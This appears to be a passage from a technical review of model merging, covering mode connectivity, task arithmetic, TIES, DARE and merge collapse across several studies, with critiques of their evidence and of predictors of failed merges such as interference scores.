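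Thin edges are an extreme case, and real low-loss regions may be much thicker. According to Ito and colleagues, Benton and colleagues extended the study of connectivity in 2021 from paths to low-loss regions with several dimensions. The argument for averaging still requires such a region to contain the average. Song and Zheng write that in very large networks the set of best solutions is often convex, which would guarantee that the average of any two best solutions is also a best solution. But spare weights alone don't make the set convex. The two-weight network has one more weight than it needs, yet the average of two different perfect settings whose weights are all positive is never perfect.

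Testing the average directly shows whether it is good. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* did this for four copies of a model, measuring the loss along the lines between all six pairs and from each copy to the merged model. The loss did not rise above the chord on any of the ten lines. The greedy soup does a similar check each time it adds a model. For independently trained networks, the alignment experiments of Sharma and colleagues support the step from low-loss lines to a good average only when the networks are very wide.

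### From one task to several

The bowl, the soups and the variance formula all concern models trained for the same task. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) describes linear mode connectivity as the dominant theory for models tuned on the same data set, and treats models tuned for different tasks as a separate problem that still lacks theory. Crisostomi makes the same division. *MERGETUNE* extends the reasoning to models from different tasks. It describes merging them as finding a solution on low-loss paths between them, and says that enforcing connectivity preserves the knowledge of both.

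A single weight is enough to show the difficulty. Let the losses on two tasks be

L₁ = 4(θ − a)² and L₂ = 4(θ − b)²,

with a and b one unit apart. A specialist at a is perfect on task 1 and has a loss of 4 on task 2. A specialist at b is the reverse. Along the line from a to b, the loss on task 1 rises smoothly from 0 to 4 and never goes above the chord or above the worse endpoint, so by either of those baselines there is no barrier. The same holds for task 2. At the midpoint, θ is half a unit from both a and b, so the loss is 4 · ¼ = 1 on each task, where each specialist had 0.

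Whether the merge succeeded depends on whether the models are compared on both tasks or on one. Averaged over the two tasks, each specialist has a loss of 2 and the merged model has a loss of 1, so a combined benchmark would rank the merged model first. On task 1 alone, the merged model is worse than the task 1 specialist. No other value of θ has a lower combined loss, so the remaining loss comes from the conflict between the tasks, and a better path or alignment would not remove it.

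Averaging can also dilute skills that do not conflict. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the losses on two tasks are 4(x − 1)² and 4(y − 1)². Two specialists start from a base model at (0, 0) and move to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (½, ½), has a loss of 1 on each task because it keeps only half of each specialist's change. Adding both task vectors to the base in full gives (1, 1), which has zero loss on both tasks. With four such specialists on four separate weights, the average keeps a quarter of each change and has a loss of 2.25 on every task, more than half the base model's loss of 4.

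## Merging models tuned for different tasks: what predicts failure

Plain averaging dilutes each specialist's change to the base model. Researchers have designed many merging methods to limit this dilution and to stop the specialists' changes from spoiling one another. Three of them recur in the evidence on failed merges:

- Task arithmetic adds the specialists' task vectors to the base model, usually after multiplying them all by the same factor. With K specialists, a factor of 1/K gives the plain average of their weights.
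- TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero and then, for every weight, discards the changes whose sign disagrees with the prevailing one. It averages what remains and adds the result to the base model.
- DARE sets a random share of each task vector's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES, can then combine the thinned task vectors.

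### How often merging helps

For *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata merged public models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. They took 12 fine-tuned versions each of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each base model, they merged 15 random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, and all 12 together. They scored every merged model on 16 benchmarks.

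They tested six methods. Model Stock moves the base model part of the way toward the average, going further when the task vectors point in similar directions. TSV-Merge and Iso-C change the main directions of the task vectors. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions of an update produced by another method. The table gives the share of merges that beat the base model and the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

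| Method | Groups of two | Groups of six | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49%, −0.02 | 100%, +0.74 | 100%, +1.02 |
| TIES | 78%, +0.11 | 87%, +0.18 | 75%, +0.13 |
| Model Stock | 53%, +0.02 | 82%, +0.09 | 100%, +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | 23%, −4.52 | 63%, −0.37 | 100%, +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | 22%, −1.41 | 8%, −2.04 | 0%, −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33%, −0.47 | 12%, −1.97 | 0%, −5.36 |

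Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains of any size, and it needed about six models. With two models, it was as likely to hurt as to help, and with all 12 it gained only about one point. Individual fine-tuned models did even worse on these general benchmarks, and only a quarter of them beat their own base model.

The paper also reports that task arithmetic beat the best individual version for three of the four base models. That comparison is unreliable because, for every base model, some individual versions scored higher than the one listed as the best. For Qwen3-4B, 75% of them did.

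TIES's results depended heavily on the size of its update. An earlier version of *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) reported that TIES lost 4.32 points on average when merging all 12 models. The published version multiplies TIES's update by 0.1, which keeps the merged model close to the base model, and the loss disappears.

The researchers suggest that the failing methods push the model out of the base model's loss basin. Their evidence is that TSV-Merge and Iso-C often moved the weights by 100 to 300 or more, while the other methods generally stayed below 50. Distance alone doesn't show that a model has left the basin, since the evolution strategies that Hoy's group tested moved Qwen3-4B by 173, mostly in harmless directions.

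These benchmarks also test abilities that the base model already has. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes a study in which the gains of many merging methods shrank or disappeared when the test required combining skills in ways that no source model had shown.

### Merging eight specialists at once

Merging can do far more damage when each model has a narrow task. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, use "merging collapse" for cases in which models that each work well lose their abilities when merged. They measure it with the merging loss:

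merging loss = (merged model's score ÷ specialist's score) − 1.

Researchers tuned each of eight base models, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families, separately on eight text-classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, then merged each base model's eight specialists with five methods. Depending on the base model, the average merging loss over the tasks was 14% to 29% for plain averaging, 14% to 34% for task arithmetic, 13% to 32% for TIES, and 13% to 28% for SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. DARE was the worst, at 21% to 66%.

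The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | What the model decides | Specialist | Plain average | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 96.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 47.7% |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 86.1% | 82.5% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
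| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 90.8% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 27.0% |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 95.3% | 88.3% | 64.4% | 50.5% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 88.0% | 74.0% | 55.4% | 31.6% |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 88.0% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 78.9% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 43.7% |

About 63% of the question pairs in QQP are not duplicates. Every method scored 63.2%, which suggests that the merged models labeled every pair "not duplicate." WNLI has two possible answers, so a score of 19.7% is much worse than guessing.

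Cao's group also merged 25 random sets of eight models from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of LoRA models built on Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the sets, the worst-hit task lost more than 30%, and only one set kept every task within 10% of its specialist.

They conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method. Differences between tasks were highly significant (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on GLUE), and differences between methods were not (p = 0.58). But they tested each factor separately, so the huge differences between tasks counted as noise in the test of methods. The method can matter a great deal, since DARE scored zero on CoLA and SST-2, where plain averaging lost little.

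### Mismatched representations and conflicting weights

TIES assumes that merges fail because specialists change the same weight in opposite directions. To test this, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with four measures of weight conflict, such as the share of weights whose changes have opposite signs. None had a statistically significant correlation with the loss under any method.

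The distance between the two specialists' hidden states (the outputs of the last layer) was a better predictor. The researchers measured it by running both models on the same inputs, five from each task. It correlated significantly with the merging loss for every method except DARE, with p-values of 0.001 to 0.006.

This evidence is useful, but the p-values overstate its strength because the 28 pairs are not independent. Each specialist appears in seven of them. The WNLI specialist had hidden states far from those of nearly all the others and the largest loss under plain averaging, so one unusual task may account for much of the correlation.

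The researchers also tested whether the measure could guide the choice of models. In one group of Lots-of-LoRAs models, TIES cut the score on the worst-hit task by 70.8%. Replacing that task's model with a more compatible one reduced the largest drop to 17.8%, and another replacement reduced it to 19.1%. Removing the one model whose score had collapsed would probably have helped anyway, so a random replacement would have been a useful control.

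Cao and colleagues support the measure with a theorem. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two specialists. Whatever method produces the merged model, it cannot be closer than Δ/2 to both of these specialists, so its squared distance from at least one of them is at least Δ²/4. This half of the theorem needs only the triangle inequality. The other half states that some weighted average keeps the squared distance from every specialist at or below

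d Δ² / (2(d+1)),

where d is the number of values in the hidden state. The paper's introduction mistakenly presents this figure as the smallest distance that any weighted average can reach. With two specialists and hidden states that mix linearly, the midpoint reaches Δ²/4, which is smaller whenever d is more than 1.

The introduction also expands "LMC", the theorem's assumption, as "Locally Modified Components", but the theorem assumes linear mode connectivity, in the strong form that every weighted average of the specialists has a training loss of at most ε. If ε is small and the loss covers all the tasks, this assumption rules out the collapse that the theorem is meant to explain.

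The proof then treats the hidden states as linear in the weights, which does not follow from connectivity as claimed, because a flat loss constrains only the model's final output. This linearity is a separate property, which held closely in the fine-tuned models that researchers tested. The evidence for the correlation with hidden-state distance is therefore mainly experimental.

### The loss barrier as a predictor

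None of these studies compared the loss barrier with the outcome of a merge. In *Are We Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler measured both. They used LoRA to tune each of three sizes of Qwen 3.5 into five specialists, one each for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. For each specialist, they found the training length with the lowest validation loss, then saved versions trained for 0.25 to 5 times that length. They merged the five specialists at each relative length.

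Plain averaging got much worse even though the barrier between pairs of specialists stayed below 0.35. By five times the optimal length, it had lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy on average over the four domains other than safety. In mathematics, the accuracy of the model made by averaging the 4B specialists fell from 64.8% at the shortest length to 20.3% at the longest.

TIES did best when the specialists were trained for one and a half to five times the optimal length, depending on model size, and scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did at the optimum. Training past the optimum makes the specialists more different from one another. The researchers hypothesize that TIES removes much of the resulting noise because it discards small and conflicting changes.

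The barrier rose as the results of plain averaging got worse, so it gave some warning for that method. But the barrier between two models is the same whichever method merges them, so it could not also predict that TIES would improve. Its size was also misleading. The specialists supposedly stayed in the pretrained model's basin, yet the averaged models lost more than two thirds of their mathematics score.

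The paper's results don't fully support its claim that merging overtrained specialists with TIES gave the best merged models at every size. The table gives average accuracy over the four domains.

| Merge | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, each on its own domain | 32.5% | 42.2% | 59.2% |
| Plain average, optimal length | 20.6% | 33.5% | 48.1% |
| Plain average, best length | 23.6% | 40.5% | 54.7% |
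| TIES, optimal length | 28.6% | 36.5% | 51.1% |
| TIES, best length | 31.1% | 39.5% | 59.8% |
| Task arithmetic, optimal length | 28.7% | 39.6% | 58.2% |
| Task arithmetic, best length | 30.9% | 43.7% | 62.3% |

Task arithmetic did better than TIES on the two larger models when its scaling factor was tuned by a search over three values. The "best length" rows use the best length for each domain separately, so no single merged model reached those averages.

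Safety behavior was more fragile than accuracy. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the plain average of the 4B specialists refused 25.5% of requests at the optimal length and 6% at five times that length. TIES refused 53.5% at the optimal length and 68.5% at three times that length.

Horoi and colleagues had asked the same question in 2025 for CLIP image models and T5 text models. According to Kozodoi's group, that study found that longer training hurt TIES and DARE as well as plain averaging. Horoi and colleagues attributed the damage to merging, which discarded what the specialists had memorized about difficult examples. They also found that a higher LoRA rank reduced the damage. Kozodoi's group used rank 16, while Horoi and colleagues used rank 8. The two studies also differ in model type, model size and training schedule, so the reason for the disagreement remains open.

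### Whether mergeability belongs to one model or to a pair

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues argue in *Will it Merge?* (2026) that a property of a single model can warn of merging failure, which would be far more convenient than a warning sign that depends on every combination. They define a model's mergeability score as its average performance on its own task after it is merged with randomly chosen others.

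Their first experiment used single facts. They took questions from PopQA, a set of questions about named people and things, that Llama-3.2-3B answered wrongly. For each question, they tuned a separate LoRA model on the Wikipedia page of its subject. This corrected the answer in 639 of 824 cases. They then merged random groups of these models with KnOTS, a method designed for LoRA, and counted how often the merged model still gave each corrected answer.

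The scores varied much more than chance would produce. The best predictor was how close the base model already was to the right answer. Corrections survived more often when the base model had given the right answer a probability close to that of its top answer. Similarly, across 81 Lots-of-LoRAs tasks, merges preserved more accuracy on those the base model could already do fairly well. In PopQA, the size of the weight changes was nearly uncorrelated with the score (correlation 0.10). In the Lots-of-LoRAs tasks, however, the models with the lowest scores had the largest changes, with an average length of 1.15, against 0.57 to 0.73 for the rest.

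Rahamim and colleagues tested whether a model's mergeability depends on its partners by merging models that had a perfect score with partners from each part of the scale. The perfect scorers kept almost the same accuracy whatever their partners' scores, and the researchers conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the individual model.

That test covers only the most robust models, which had already survived every merge in the scoring trials. Models in the middle of the scale might depend more on which models they are merged with. Scores also depend on the merging method. On Qwen2.5-3B, plain averaging left more models with high scores than TIES did, and TIES left more than KnOTS.

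Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that whether a model merges well depends on the partner model and the merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP image models on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For each pair, they computed 28 measures before merging, including the distance between the task vectors, the overlap between their main directions, and the similarity of the models' activations. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict the merged models' accuracy and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

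The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and the model. It averaged 0.54 for one CLIP model and 0.65 for the other, so the measures explained roughly 30% and 42% of the variation in accuracy.

The distance between the two models' gradients was the most consistent predictor. The researchers ran each model on a few examples from the tasks and calculated how the loss would change with each weight in its image encoder. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods and in both CLIP models. Leaving out the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 in one CLIP model and 0.13 in the other, more than leaving out any other group of measures.

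The most important measures otherwise differed by merging method. Plain averaging, DARE and TSV-Merge had the same top five, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different five. Across all combinations, the top five overlapped by 64% on average, and the direction of each measure's effect agreed in 79% of cases. Song and Zheng's survey gives lower figures for the same study, 46.7% and 55.3%, apparently from an earlier version.

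These results do not directly refute Rahamim's, because one study merged groups of language models tuned with LoRA and scored each model separately, while the other merged pairs of image models and averaged the accuracy over both tasks. A direct test would predict each pair's result from one score for each model and measure how much variation remains unexplained. Cao's results fit either view, because WNLI did badly under nearly every method, but it was always merged with the same seven partners.

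Zhou and colleagues call their most stable measures necessary but not sufficient for a good merge. A correlation cannot establish necessity, and because these measures explain less than half of the variation, some pairs may merge well despite dissimilar gradients. None of their 28 measures is a loss barrier, so the study does not show how connectivity would compare with gradient distance as a predictor.

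### Predicting a collapse from the weights

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failures before building the merged model. Their main example combines Math and Coder, two specialists made from Qwen2.5-7B by continued pretraining. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the base model solved 82.8%, Math 84.4% and Coder 81.8%, but the merged model solved only 22.0%.

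Lee and colleagues made that merged model by shrinking the longer task vector to the length of the shorter one, averaging the two, and adding only half of the result to the base model. The base model's mean score over six benchmarks was 68.0%. It fell to 49.5% with half of the average added and to 28.8% with all of it.

One predictor of merging failure starts from how much the specialists (the models tuned for different tasks) disagree. For each weight, interference is the variance of the specialists' scaled changes. If two specialists' scaled changes to a weight are +3 and −1, the average is 1 and the interference is ((3−1)² + (−1−1)²)/2 = 4. If both are +3, the interference is zero.

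Suppose each specialist's change consists of a shared useful part and an independent error with variance v. Averaging K specialists leaves an error with variance v/K. Multiplying the average by c before adding it to the base model leaves an error with standard deviation c√(v/K). Lee and colleagues substitute the measured interference, averaged over the feed-forward weights, for v. The interference score is therefore

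c √(average interference / K),

with c = 1/K by default. It requires only the weights and takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7B model.

In this study, a merge counts as destructive if its mean score falls more than 10 points below the base model's or its perplexity exceeds 100. Of 22 merges from four model families, seven were destructive, 15 were harmless, and none fell in between. Five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones had a predictor score above 0.0019. The table shows some examples.

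| Merge | Score (thousandths) | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Math and Coder | 4.25 | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Math and Finance | 0.65 | 68.1% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B math and chat | 0.23 | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder and Coder-Instruct | 0.19 | 68.1% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Math, Coder and Instruct | 0.04 | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Tulu-3 and Tulu-3-DPO | 0.002 | 59.3% | 64.5% |

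The researchers then fixed the threshold and forecast the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them. Twelve forecasts were correct, compared with nine if they had predicted "harmless" every time. The score correctly flagged three of the five destructive merges but missed Math with Finance and Coder with Coder-Instruct, the two most damaging 7B merges in the set.

The interference score can miss a barrier between the base model and the specialists, as the Coder pair shows. Coder-Instruct is a tuned version of Coder, so the two models' changes from Qwen2.5 are mostly similar and interfere little. But adding half of their average change to Qwen2.5 puts the merged model roughly midway between Qwen2.5 and Coder, and the code scores of similar models drop sharply along that line. Measuring the barrier between Qwen2.5 and Coder would probably have given a warning.

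The size of the update may explain much of the interference score's success. Lee and colleagues report that the squared length of the average update separated destructive from harmless merges almost as well as interference did. Both ranked a randomly chosen destructive merge above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 98% of the time. Measures of sign conflict tended to rank harmless merges above destructive ones, consistent with Cao's finding that weight conflicts are poor predictors of failure.

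Task vector length also explains why adding the general Instruct model as a third component made the Math and Coder merge harmless. The method shrinks every task vector to the length of the shortest, and the Instruct model's is very short because that model is very close to the base. The merge hardly moves from the base model, so it keeps the base's abilities and gains few of the specialists'.

Lee and colleagues also tested when merging becomes destructive by continuing to pretrain one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. The score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, and merging was still harmless after each copy had trained on a billion tokens. Further training at five times the learning rate improved both copies on their own text. Merging then became destructive, as the researchers had predicted, and the merged model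 performed 20.3 points worse than the base model.

Their repair, PRISM, averages the scaled task vectors first. In each layer, it then computes a threshold

λ = σ √(2 ln n),

where σ is the square root of the layer's average interference and n the number of weights merged in that layer. PRISM sets changes smaller than λ to zero and reduces the others by λ. A layer has about a hundred million such weights, so a change must be about six times as large as the typical disagreement to survive. Almost none are, and a minimum rule keeps 0.1% of them.

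For Math and Coder, PRISM brought GSM8K back to 81.4% and the six-benchmark mean to 67.8%, both the same as the base model. The repaired model scored 30.2% on MATH, a harder set of problems, and 51.2% on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 53.6% for the Math specialist and 59.8% for Coder, respectively.

The repaired update is only 2.2% as long as the plain average's. As a control, the researchers shrank the plain average to the same length, which also avoided the collapse and gave a mean of 68.1%. In a separate HumanEval test of code, PRISM scored 65.9%, against 62.2% for this control and 62.8% for the base model. Most of the repair therefore comes from staying close to the base model.

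PRISM did not repair the two merges that the score had missed. It keeps the plain average when opposing signs account for less than a tenth of the interference, on the assumption that the differences then hold useful knowledge. Both merges fell below that limit.

### Why adding more specialists stops helping

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, tried to explain why merging more models brings diminishing returns. They treat the weights of n LoRA specialists as random values with mean zero, variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two specialists. As in Ramé's formula, the variance of their plain average is then

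σ² (ρ + (1−ρ)/n).

Each added specialist therefore changes the result less. If every new specialist must lower the variance by at least Δ, the paper gives the limit n ≤ σ²(1−ρ)/Δ. By the same formula, adding the n-th specialist lowers the variance by σ²(1−ρ)/(n(n−1)). This gives the tighter limit n(n−1) ≤ σ²(1−ρ)/Δ. If σ²(1−ρ)/Δ is 100, the paper's limit allows 100 specialists and the tighter one allows ten.

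Lower variance is only loosely connected to performance. It helps when the differences between models are noise, as in soups of models trained for one task. When models are trained for different tasks, their differences include the skills the merge is supposed to combine.

The experiments do show gains leveling off as more models are merged. The researchers merged two to ten specialists with GENOME and Model Swarms, two methods that search for good combinations. With GENOME, accuracy on a set of commonsense questions rose from 64.5% with two specialists to 71.1% with six, then slipped to 69.9% with ten. On most other benchmarks, going beyond four specialists changed results about as little as changing the random seed. The final version, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), extends the tests from 12 benchmarks to 19. Hitit's gains with task arithmetic also leveled off, reaching half a point with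 four models and one point with 12.

### Whether a good merge needs connectivity

Mode connectivity may still be necessary for a good merge, even though the failures above show that it is not sufficient. *MERGETUNE* takes this position and suggests that weight averaging gives unstable results when the models are too far apart to be connected.

Some evidence suggests that a merge may fail only when a large barrier separates one of the models from its base. All seven destructive merges in Lee's study include a specialist made by long continued pretraining, and other researchers have found large barriers between specialists of this kind and their base models. In 28 further pairs of public models without a code specialist, the interference score stayed below half the threshold.

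Merging can succeed even if the loss is not low along the whole line between the two models. Plain averaging uses only the midpoint, which can be good even if the endpoints are bad, as it was for the noisy checkpoints in stochastic weight averaging. Other methods produce models that are not on the line, as in the earlier example where adding both task vectors in full gave a better model than the average.

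MERGETUNE's answer to missing connectivity is to train for it. It starts from CLIP and a version of CLIP that someone has already tuned for a narrower task. It then continues training the tuned version toward weights w that have a low-loss straight line to each of the two. Let w₁ be the original weights, w₂ the tuned weights and L₂ the loss on the narrower task. The method minimizes

L₂(w) + λ‖w − w₁‖² + β · average over α of L₂(w₂ + α(w − w₂)).

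The last term keeps the loss low along the line from the tuned model to w. Doing the same for the line from the original CLIP model to w would require CLIP's pretraining data, which is not public. The method instead penalizes w's distance from the original weights, which is justified if the loss curves upward equally in every direction around them. The penalty therefore encourages connectivity to CLIP, but the method does not measure the pretraining loss between CLIP and w.

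The researchers tested MERGETUNE on 11 image data sets, training on half of the classes and testing on both halves. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracies on trained and new classes, which is low if either accuracy is low. CoOp, which adapts CLIP by learning vectors that take the place of words in its text prompts, scored 71.7%. Merging it with the original CLIP lowered the score to 66.3% with TIES and 70.6% with DARE, while MERGETUNE raised it to 77.2%. MERGETUNE improved three stronger ways of adapting CLIP by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

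The distance penalty may account for most of the large gain. For models that learn prompts, setting β to zero removes the connectivity term and reduces MERGETUNE to KgCoOp, an existing method that scored 77.0% on the same test.
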